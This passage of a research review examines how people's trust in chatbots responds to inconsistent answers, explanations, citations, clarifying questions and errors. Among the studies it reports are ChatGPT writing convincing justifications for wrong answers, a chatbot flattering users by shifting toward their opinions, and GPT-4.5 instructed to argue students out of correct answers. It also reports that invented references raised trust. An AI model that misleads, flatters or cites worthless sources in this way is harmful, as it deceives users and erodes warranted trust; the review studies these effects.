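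A correlation between two self-reports also can't show whether noticing inconsistency lowered students' trust or students who already distrusted the chatbot looked harder for faults. Some students may give more critical answers to every question. To show cause and effect, the researchers would have needed a second group that received replies in a single style.

The study also doesn't show that inconsistency is harmless to performance. With 31 people, a measured correlation of 0.068 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.3 to 0.4. And since everyone saw the same mixture of styles, we can't tell from the study whether they would have scored higher with a consistent chatbot.

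One study suggests that people may call a chatbot inconsistent when its replies differ only in style. The researchers varied how organised and clear the replies were, but not whether they were correct. Of the 29 students who answered a question about what had affected their understanding, 25 chose badly organised replies and 14 chose inconsistent ones.

### Inconsistent answers and mistaken identity

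Some models have given false answers about who made them. Google's Gemini-Pro answered that it was made by the Chinese company Baidu when asked in Chinese. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found such mistakes, which they call identity confusion, in 7 of 27 models. They then surveyed 208 people who used language models to see whether identity confusion put them off more than other faults.

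The survey first asked which of several kinds of task people used language models for. It then described faults a model might have and asked which tasks they would still give a model with each fault.

| Imagined fault | Change in the number of tasks chosen |
|---|---|
| The model says that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 | −13.7% |
| It gives inconsistent answers when asked the same question twice | −28.3% |
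| It makes one of six mistakes about its identity or abilities | −34.5% to −40.6% |

People's tolerance for inconsistency depended heavily on the task. The number who would use an inconsistent model for education fell from 113 to 56, but the number for creative writing stayed at 102. A storyteller who wants several plots may even prefer varied answers.

Perhaps surprisingly, inconsistency put people off twice as much as a plain arithmetic mistake. People may have thought a mistake about decimals affects only arithmetic, while inconsistency could affect any answer. Identity confusion may also raise suspicions about the company. When asked what likely caused it, 30% of respondents chose plagiarism of another model, although the researchers concluded that the models were making the claims up.

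Respondents read a one-line description and predicted their own reactions, so these figures don't measure how people behave after a real conflict. The answers also aren't strictly comparable, because the first question asked what people used models for, while the later ones asked what they would let a faulty model do. This may be why the number of people choosing entertainment rose from 65 to 85 when the model falsely claimed medical skill, since the claim itself seems unlikely to have made the model that much more entertaining.

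### Real and apparent contradictions

No published study appears to compare how people react to real contradictions with how they react to answers that only look contradictory, for instance because they rest on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues come closest by comparing conflicting passages with paraphrases, but two paraphrases that both name the United Kingdom don't look contradictory. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examines inconsistencies in models' explanations, which is a different question.

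Researchers could test this directly by showing one group two true replies about ibuprofen, one about a single tablet and the other about daily use, and showing another group two replies about the same dose that can't both be true. If trust fell equally in both groups, people would be penalising chatbots for differences that aren't mistakes. Researchers could then add the missing detail about the dose and measure whether trust recovered.

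Researchers would have to ask people which pairs of answers look contradictory, because software is only a rough substitute for human judgment. In *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 2,976 people rated how similar pairs of model answers were in meaning. Across all the pairs, the best of four automatic measures correlated at 0.75 with people's ratings. The measures generally did worse on real users' requests than on questions about short stories.

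Research on personalised advice doesn't show how people react to conflicting answers either, because each person usually sees only their own version. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the person's circumstances. When it fitted its arguments to those circumstances and the person's values, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. Their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness and correctness didn't detectably change. Two similar people could have received opposite recommendations, each presented as suited to them, but the study doesn't show how they would have reacted to seeing each other's.

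Seeing a chatbot change its position during a conversation doesn't always reduce people's trust in it. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinion or kept a balanced view. Moving towards the user's opinion increased trust when the chatbot's tone was neutral but reduced it when the tone was flattering, apparently because the agreement seemed less authentic. Since the chatbot that changed its position was also the one that agreed with people, they may have been rewarding the agreement and overlooking the inconsistency.

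*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that people trusted a chatbot that opposed their views less than a balanced one (4.56 against 5.49), and some complained that its stance was inconsistent. But they may have trusted it less simply because it disagreed with them.

Differences between model versions are easier to notice, especially when a company replaces a familiar model. After OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, many objected. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes complaints that GPT-5 was less dependable and less pleasant to work with, and that users had lost the right to choose. At least one user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) complained that the new version "sometimes contradicts itself", rather than that it contradicted GPT-4o. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and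 Excitement* (2026), which analyses Reddit posts about several releases, also reports complaints about invented facts, ignored instructions and a changed personality.

None of these three studies tests how people react when old and new versions of a model give different answers to the same question. The new version may have corrected a mistake or drawn on information the old one lacked, so the conflict isn't necessarily a reason to trust it less.

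## Whether explanations, sources and clarifying questions restore trust

A user who notices that a chatbot's two replies differ may ask it to explain the difference. The chatbot could also link to its sources, offer a way to check the answer, or ask for details it needs. Researchers have tested all of these measures, but most of the experiments compare different versions of an answer and don't start with people who have already lost trust. They therefore give better evidence about what raises or lowers trust than about what restores it.

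### Three kinds of explanation

An explanation of the advice about ibuprofen could do any of three jobs:

| What it explains | Example | What would make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Why the answer is right | "An occasional dose is fine because most of the risk comes from regular use" | The reason is false or doesn't support the answer |
| Why the model is unsure | "My sources disagree about people with weak kidneys" | The model's doubt has another cause |
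| Why two answers are compatible | "One reply was about a single tablet and the other about daily use" | The replies really did conflict |

A language model writes explanations in the same way as the rest of its text, so an explanation need not describe how the model reached its answer. To prepare an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced a plausible paragraph every time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that explanations from existing fact-checking methods are often unfaithful to the model's process or ignore its uncertainty.

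Nine of the 16 people Kim's team interviewed thought that ChatGPT's explanations described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. Some got this impression from step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and others from linked sources. A few strongly disagreed, including one who said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

An explanation can still be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. If the chatbot says that most of the risk comes from regular use, the man can check that with a pharmacist.

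### Explanations and sources in one experiment

The 16 interviewees had first used ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in nine. (In the remaining case it gave no answer.)

Participants then tried the questions again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step" or "I think you are wrong. Try again". Only three of 47 final answers changed, all from wrong to right. But participants became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight, so the follow-up raised their confidence more often than it improved their answers. Over both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One participant accepted a calculation about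 a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

With so few people, these sessions could only suggest what to test. In the main experiment, 308 American adults answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, using replies from a fictional AI called Theta. Each reply was either right or wrong, came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and came with or without three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once (a 2 × 2 × 2 design). They could open the links but had agreed not to search the web themselves.

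The first two columns of figures show how often people's final answers matched Theta's. The last two, calculated from those results, show how many final answers would be right if Theta were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time, assuming people reacted the same way.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy, AI 50% right | Accuracy, AI 90% right |
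|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When nothing was added to the answers, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones. This is because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

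Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers did not report the difference as significant. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated how well the reply justified its answer at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, which suggests that the explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations also reduced the share of answers people wanted to ask a follow-up question about, from roughly two thirds to 28%, whether or not the answer was right.

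Sources had a more useful effect, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. The difference between these effects was statistically significant, although the rise for right answers alone was not. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. This gap may partly reflect that careful people open more links. People who opened links still got most of these questions wrong, although the linked pages were real, relevant and generally accurate. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

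On these figures, people would be most accurate with sources but no explanation if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time, and with both if it is right more often. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people who saw both would still get only 74% right, while accepting every answer would get them 90%. Most of their mistakes would come from rejecting right answers.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

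Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. In another, it said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

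People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent and about 73% when there was no explanation. A visible contradiction cancelled most or all of the persuasion that an explanation added, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers. Perhaps they didn't read as far as the figures in the explanation, or didn't do the arithmetic.

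This evidence is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the researchers found the contradictions in ChatGPT's explanations rather than assigning them at random. The wrong answers to those three questions may have been less believable even without a contradiction. A fairer test would show different people the same wrong answer with either a consistent or a contradictory explanation. It would also include right answers with contradictory explanations, which this experiment lacked. Conflicts between several answers made people more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike, and conflicts within an explanation might do the same.

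### Mistakes in displayed reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, deliberately put mistakes into an AI's explanations. They showed each of 800 people the AI's judgment of whether the behaviour in one illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, along with its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning had no mistakes, and the rest left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. The researchers also randomly varied whether the wording was hedged ("perhaps", "seems"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

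| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the judgment (1 to 7) | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most of the contradictions when the researchers asked them to look for errors, and they trusted the system less when the reasoning contained one. They were much worse at noticing missing steps. The man could likewise miss the gap in "an occasional dose is fine because most of the risk comes from regular use", which contains nothing obviously false but leaves out his kidneys. Missing steps also seem to be the most common fault in practice. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine reasoning from six AI models that can interpret images, and it found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of explanations,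 depending on the model. Some of these steps may have been too obvious to need stating.

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Trust was similar across the three, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70, and so was agreement. A company that measured only trust would therefore miss that confident wording was leading its users to overlook mistakes.

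These percentages appear to include the explanations with no mistakes, because their average is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the average for the three flawed kinds. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors, real or imaginary. But its effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that it also hid real mistakes. The results may not carry over to factual questions, since people can reject a moral judgment simply because they disagree with it.

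### Citations as a sign of quality

People often treat a citation as evidence without reading the source. The people interviewed for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, a study of how people use chatbots and the news, took linked sources as assurance that an answer was accurate.

To measure how citations affect trust, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. To find relevant citations, the researchers searched Google for ChatGPT's finished answer and attached the top results, so the answer was not based on the cited pages. Other participants saw random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

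People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. People could see a citation's web address by hovering over the citation, but did so for fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. Those who did tended to trust the answer less. Either the address lowered their trust, or they checked because they already had doubts.

According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the detailed results are less clear. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so at least some people noticed the difference. The paper directly compares random citations with none only for answers whose citations people had checked. Those answers averaged a rating of 7.55 and answers without citations averaged 7.73, which is not a significant difference. Random citations therefore seem to give no advantage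 once people look at them.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence that bad references can raise trust. Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and measured trust on a seven-point scale. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points, with no detectable difference between valid references and broken or invented ones. This means a company could raise trust slightly with references that don't support its answers.

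Highlighting passages according to the AI's confidence in them lowered trust by 0.16 points. Trust fell more when people saw only low-confidence passages highlighted in orange than when they also saw high-confidence ones in green. No group saw only the green highlighting, so we don't know how that would affect trust. A general description of how AI search works, including its "pros" and "cons", had no effect on trust on average.

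Neither study shows whether these features helped people judge accuracy. Ding and colleagues didn't record which answers were right, and Li and Aral changed only what surrounded the answers. People may base their trust ratings partly on how professional an answer looks. *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people pairs of answers drawn from retrieved documents, one objectively better than the other, and found that people's trust did not always match the answers' quality.

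### Buttons for checking an answer

If people seldom open links, a chatbot could make checking easier or require it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) had 477 people try an AI health assistant that gave them false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was chattier for some people than for others. People saw either no verification feature, a small warning icon, or a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some of those with the button had to press it, while the rest could ignore it.

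People found the chattier assistant more credible, and the icon alone didn't help. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those with a choice pressed it. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the group required to press the button provides better evidence that checking itself lowers trust.

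Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. A button that made people suspicious of everything would have done just as well. To test whether the button helps people tell true answers from false ones, researchers would have to include true answers and see whether trust in those held up or rose after a check.

People also have to decide that an answer needs checking. Yazan (2026) found that this depended mainly on how much people already trusted chatbots, not on features of the answer. Some checked regardless of the context, and others trusted the chatbot by default. A warm conversational style also made people agree with the chatbot more when it was wrong. People who consulted other AI systems tended to be more accurate, but those who used an ordinary web search did not. More encouragingly, CNTI's interviewees said they checked when the stakes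 were high or when an answer contradicted what they believed, though they may have been describing their habits at their best. Checking answers that contradict a belief also won't catch a wrong answer that agrees with it.

### Explaining doubt

Readers can't tell from a percentage such as "31% certain" where the doubt comes from. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) proposed a method called CLUE to explain this. It finds the passages whose agreement or conflict most affects the model's certainty, then has the model describe that effect in words.

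*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports what seems to be the only direct test of such explanations with people. The 208 participants each saw eight claims, along with an AI's verdict on whether each was true and the AI's certainty as a percentage. One group also saw reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt, a second saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw no reasons, only a sentence repeating the verdict and percentage. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

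| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt | 71.4% | 32.1% | 3.80 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 3.88 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 3.32 |

People found both kinds of explanation helpful, but neither had a detectable effect on how often they used the AI's verdicts, how confident they were or how much they trusted the system. With about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed small effects. The study's design also gave explanations of doubt little chance to help. The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was right equally often when its certainty was high and when it was low, so its doubts didn't indicate which verdicts were wrong. Explaining those doubts could help only by revealing a flaw in the AI's reasoning.

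One explanation did reveal such a flaw. The AI had correctly classified as false the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it, but with only 31% certainty. One of its sources had a headline denying that a professor had made this claim. The AI counted the headline as evidence against the claim, then counted the words "never generate" from the same headline as evidence for it. An alert reader could see that this part of the uncertainty was unfounded. But such explanations are hard to read, and one participant found some of them "very contradictory and confused".

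People in all three groups were good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, using about 73% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones. The evidence documents may be the reason. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, which is far more reading than researchers usually see when people have to follow a link. Reading them took little effort, and participants had been asked to judge the AI. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed. It may also have helped that participants could decline a verdict without having to supply a better one.

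Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups that had one. The diagram of arguments in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* had a similar effect. Of the 48 people who saw it, 12 never checked anything outside the answer, compared with five of those who saw a single percentage and four of those who saw shaded words.

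No published study seems to have tested the effect of explaining why two answers are compatible. The man would need such an explanation if his two replies about ibuprofen rested on different assumptions. A good experiment would also include pairs of answers that really conflict, each with a plausible but false explanation of why they are compatible. Otherwise, an explanation that reassured everyone would look like a success even if it also persuaded people to overlook real contradictions. This risk is serious because ChatGPT could justify either answer to a factual question, and people rated its justifications equally highly.

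### Asking before answering

A chatbot could avoid some apparent contradictions by first asking the man how often he plans to take ibuprofen. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how clarifying questions affect the way people read the answer that follows.

Each of the 180 participants asked an AI assistant for help with three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before each answer and followed their choices. Every participant got one answer that met all the stated requirements and two answers that each failed to meet one. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week might say she preferred to install it herself. The assistant would recommend a lock she could install, but it would take two weeks to arrive.

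| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| "The assistant understood" my needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

When the assistant asked clarifying questions, people were more likely to accept its answers, and the increase was similar for correct and faulty ones. People also felt better understood and more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant did not change significantly. They seem to have concluded only that this particular answer needed less scrutiny.

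Part of the increase in acceptance was justified. Without questions, the assistant had to guess people's preferences, so even a correct answer might not be what they wanted. When it asked questions, people requested changes for reasons of taste to 11% of answers, down from 19%. But they were also more likely to miss mistakes on the subjects it had asked about, accepting 60% of answers with such a mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake was on a subject it hadn't mentioned. A user who has just explained how she wants to install a lock, and sees that the answer follows her preference, may assume that the assistant has dealt with the rest of the installation too.

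The researchers kept the number of mistakes the same in both groups, so the experiment did not measure the main benefit of clarifying questions, which is that they can make answers more accurate. People accepted 39% of faulty answers without clarifying questions and 52% with them. If those rates stayed the same, the questions would reduce the number of faulty answers people accept only if they cut the number of faulty answers by more than a quarter (39 ÷ 52 = 0.75), for example from 20 in 100 to fewer than 15. Asking about the dose might easily do that for the ibuprofen question, where the right advice depends on the dose, but asking which colour of lock someone prefers would not.

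### More trust or better judgment

The experiments that recorded what people accepted let readers compare the measures. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to people who saw the same kind of answer without the added feature.

| Measure | Accepting right answers | Accepting wrong answers | Rated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the answer | +11.0 | +4.6 | Not measured |
| Links to good sources | +6.2 | −10.0 | Not measured |
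| Explanation and links | +12.7 | −1.3 | Not measured |
| Reasons for the AI's doubt | −1.4 | −3.4 | No detectable change |
| Clarifying questions | +15 | +13 | No detectable change |

Of these measures, links to good sources have the best evidence of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations and clarifying questions mainly make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, which helps if the AI is usually right but is dangerous if it is often wrong. Experiments show that citations raise trust even when they are worthless, so the benefit of links depends on their quality and on people reading them. Verification buttons can lower trust in false answers, but nobody has yet shown that they don't also lower trust in true ones.

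Based on these results, evidence is best placed next to the claim it supports, where people will read it. For example, the AI could show the man with the headache the sentence about ibuprofen from the official lisinopril leaflet, so that he can check whether the warning applies to a single tablet.

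## How trust falls after an error and what brings it back

The man with the headache may use the same chatbot for months, and his trust in it will depend on how its earlier answers turned out. Most experiments on hedges and explanations can't show this effect because they measure trust in a single sitting.

### A running tally

Suppose he keeps a mental tally of the chatbot's right and wrong answers. He starts with 8 points for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, based partly on answers he has checked and partly on what he expected beforehand. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(8,2). Its average, 8/(8 + 2), is his estimate of the chatbot's reliability, 80%. If the next answer is wrong, the belief becomes Beta(8,3) and the average falls to 8/11, or 73%. It then takes four right answers to bring the average back to 12/15, or 80%.

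The tally weights right and wrong answers equally. Recovery takes four right answers because a system that is right 80% of the time gives four right answers for each wrong one. A user who thinks the chatbot is right 95% of the time needs 19 right answers to make up for one error, so people can be slow to regain trust without holding an irrational grudge. The tally also explains why an error can lower trust more than a right answer raises it, as it did in Warren and colleagues' screenshot experiment. If someone expects three quarters of the answers to be right, an error moves the average three times as far as a right answer does.

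He could also keep separate tallies for confident and hedged answers, starting with Beta(9,1) for confident ones and Beta(6,4) for hedged ones.

| Kind of answer | Believed reliability | After one error | Right answers of that kind needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90% | 82% | 9 |
| Hedged | 60% | 55% | 1 or 2 |

An error, scored as zero, lowers an average of *m* over *n* points by *m*/(*n* + 1). The more a user expected of an answer, the more trust he loses when it is wrong. A hedged error also leaves his opinion of the confident answers unchanged. But this holds only if he notices the hedge and counts the answer separately. If he keeps one tally, a hedged error lowers his trust as much as any other.

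### A betting game

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested how confident errors affect later decisions. The 297 participants each saw 60 questions, along with a simulated AI's answer and confidence score for each one. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10¢ on their judgment, and immediately found out whether they had won or lost.

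They could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a large bet didn't always mean they trusted the answer. Someone who saw "30%" and bet 9¢ against the answer was trusting the score. People who thought their verdict was more likely right than wrong would have earned the most, on average, by betting the full 10¢, so smaller bets are a sign of caution.

The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with confidence scores of 45% to 85% on its right answers and 20% to 55% on its wrong ones. The paper calls these scores calibrated, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better than they matched the chance of being right, since every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. Someone who used the scores perfectly would have judged about 91% of the answers correctly. A control group saw only these normal questions. Other groups saw ten normal questions, then one to nine wrong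 answers in a row with scores of 70% or more, then normal questions again.

| Confident errors in a row | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Verdicts right, up to question 40 | Verdicts right, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
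| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

Five confident errors lowered people's bets by 1.4¢ compared with their earlier bets. One error lowered them by 0.5¢, which was not statistically significant in a group of 27. Longer runs of errors didn't lower bets any further, perhaps because people began to bet against the high scores.

After question 40, people who had seen five confident errors judged 90% of the answers correctly, almost as many as the control group. They could use the scores well again, but they still bet much less. After the errors, they earned 4.0¢ per question, compared with 5.2¢ in the control group, mostly because they bet less.

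The tally predicts a faster recovery. Five errors would lower Beta(9,1) to 9/15, or 60%. The remaining 45 questions included about 24 answers with scores above 55%, all of them right, which would raise the average to 33/39, or 85%. Bets showed no such rise. One possible reason is that the tally assumes the system's reliability is fixed, while a person who has seen it fail five times in a row may reasonably suspect it will fail again.

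The results fit the prediction that hedged errors reduce trust less. The control group saw about 18 wrong answers, none with a score above 55%, and its bets still rose during the game. The group with five confident errors saw only three or four more wrong answers in total, but bet much less. The test is imperfect because those five errors came in a row. A stricter test would have shown another group five wrong answers in a row with low scores.

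Unnecessary doubt also lowered people's earnings. Another group saw five correct answers with low confidence scores. Their bets fell less than bets did after confident errors, but they earned only 4.2¢ per question afterwards.

Mistrust also spread from one topic to another. When Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and put confident errors in only one of them, bets fell by 0.94¢ on that topic and by 0.53¢ on the other. People seem to judge an AI's reliability partly by topic, so a wrong answer about ibuprofen might make the man somewhat more suspicious of the chatbot's answers about film credits.

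### Trust in language models over several conversations

The people in the betting game always found out whether the AI was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people don't find out. In one of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 reasoning questions, and some of them then discussed five of those questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers had the model argue for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer the student had been very sure of (95% on average).

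| | Persuaded in the fifth conversation, after four right answers | Persuaded in the fifth conversation, after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn it | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback relied much less on a model that had misled them, but the model's record made no significant difference to students who received none. A good record can also make a system's next mistake more harmful, because people trust it more. Two thirds of the students who had seen the model proved right four times gave up a correct answer when the model disagreed with it.

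People seem to trust language models from the start. In another experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four conversations, the figures were 90% and 51% if the adviser had been right every time, and neither rise was significant. If the adviser had been right twice and wrong twice, they were 55% and 45%. Mistakes therefore seem to have reduced the model's influence more than the human advisers', although it still persuaded at least as many people.

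Students were also poor at working out why a model had been wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the consistently wrong model had been instructed to mislead students. When asked to rate possible explanations from 1 to 7 for likelihood, students who had used this model gave honest errors an average of 5.7 and instructions to mislead an average of 5.9.

### What users report

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 language model users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false answers. Trust was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%.

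These figures don't show how much a false answer reduces trust. Only 68% of the respondents knew they had received one, and some lost trust only when they saw the survey's own example. "Unchanged" can also describe very different people, including one who was "very skeptical from the beginning" and others who still trust the chatbot almost completely. In the tally model, trust would change little for the skeptic, who expected little, and for the others if they had already received many good answers.

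Some respondents adjusted their trust to the stakes. One fully trusted the chatbot when mistakes didn't matter, but said that "if it has to be correct, then it's more like 70-80%". Another had become suspicious of ChatGPT but didn't use it any less. About half said they checked answers selectively, and 38% said they always did. The 38% figure is probably too high, given how seldom people open links in experiments.

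### Algorithm aversion

Losing trust in a system after an error can be reasonable, but people may then turn to a less accurate alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well business students would do, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in all five studies. But people who had seen its forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it forecast more accurately than the person.

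In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Afterwards they were about as confident in the model as in themselves, yet most chose the human.

They may have been right to lose confidence in the model, since its forecasts in that study missed by more than 20 percentile points on average. But they overlooked that their own forecasts missed by more. The man with the headache could make the same mistake if he stopped asking the chatbot after one wrong answer and relied on a friend's guess. Ringing a pharmacist instead would be sensible.

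### Apologies, explanations and corrections

In the tally model, an apology shouldn't restore any trust, because it doesn't count as a right answer. An explanation could help if it shows where the system is likely to fail. For example, if the chatbot says it overlooked the man's lisinopril, he can learn to mention his medicines each time and keep trusting its other answers.

Explanations seem to raise trust after an error. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed 294 people through three rounds of simulated financial advice. A single error greatly reduced their trust. An explanation afterwards helped restore it, with signs that it rose above its original level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation. But an explanation alone doesn't make later advice more accurate,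 so if trust did end higher than it began, people may have been responding to how sensible the explanation sounded.

People also tend to prefer apologies that explain what went wrong. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people a chatbot's mistakes with pairs of apologies. Each apology either just said "I'm sorry", expressed sympathy or explained the cause of the mistake. People generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured sympathy when the chatbot had assumed that a woman would want to be a nurse or teacher, and had no clear preference when it had invented a citation. The study measured which apology people liked, not whether they trusted the chatbot afterwards, and every apology came with a successful correction.

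A chatbot may also do better to correct its own mistakes than to leave that to another source. In Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which told them something false, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot later corrected the mistake. All three corrections reduced the false belief about equally but affected opinions of Drew differently.

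| Who corrected the mistake | Trust in Drew (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 |

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to the chatbot's credibility. The experiment can't establish this, because it had no group in which the mistake went uncorrected and didn't compare trust before and after the mistake. It shows only that people thought better of Drew when Drew made the correction. The researchers also knew which statement was false, whereas a real chatbot may replace a right answer with a wrong one, as the small models in *Room to Reconsider* sometimes did.

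There is more research on trust repair with robots, but its findings are mixed. *Oops* and two other papers summarise it:

- Combining an apology with an explanation is among the most effective repairs, according to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026).
- Denying a mistake can be worse than doing nothing, and breaking a promise to improve lowers trust more than simpler repairs do, according to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026).
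- In one experiment with repeated failures, no apology, denial, promise or explanation restored trust to its original level, according to *When Robots Say No* (2025), although the robot may have failed again too soon for trust to recover.

The warning about promises probably matters for chatbots. A chatbot that promises to be more careful next time usually can't keep that promise, because a conversation doesn't retrain the underlying model.

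### Preventing a loss or repairing it

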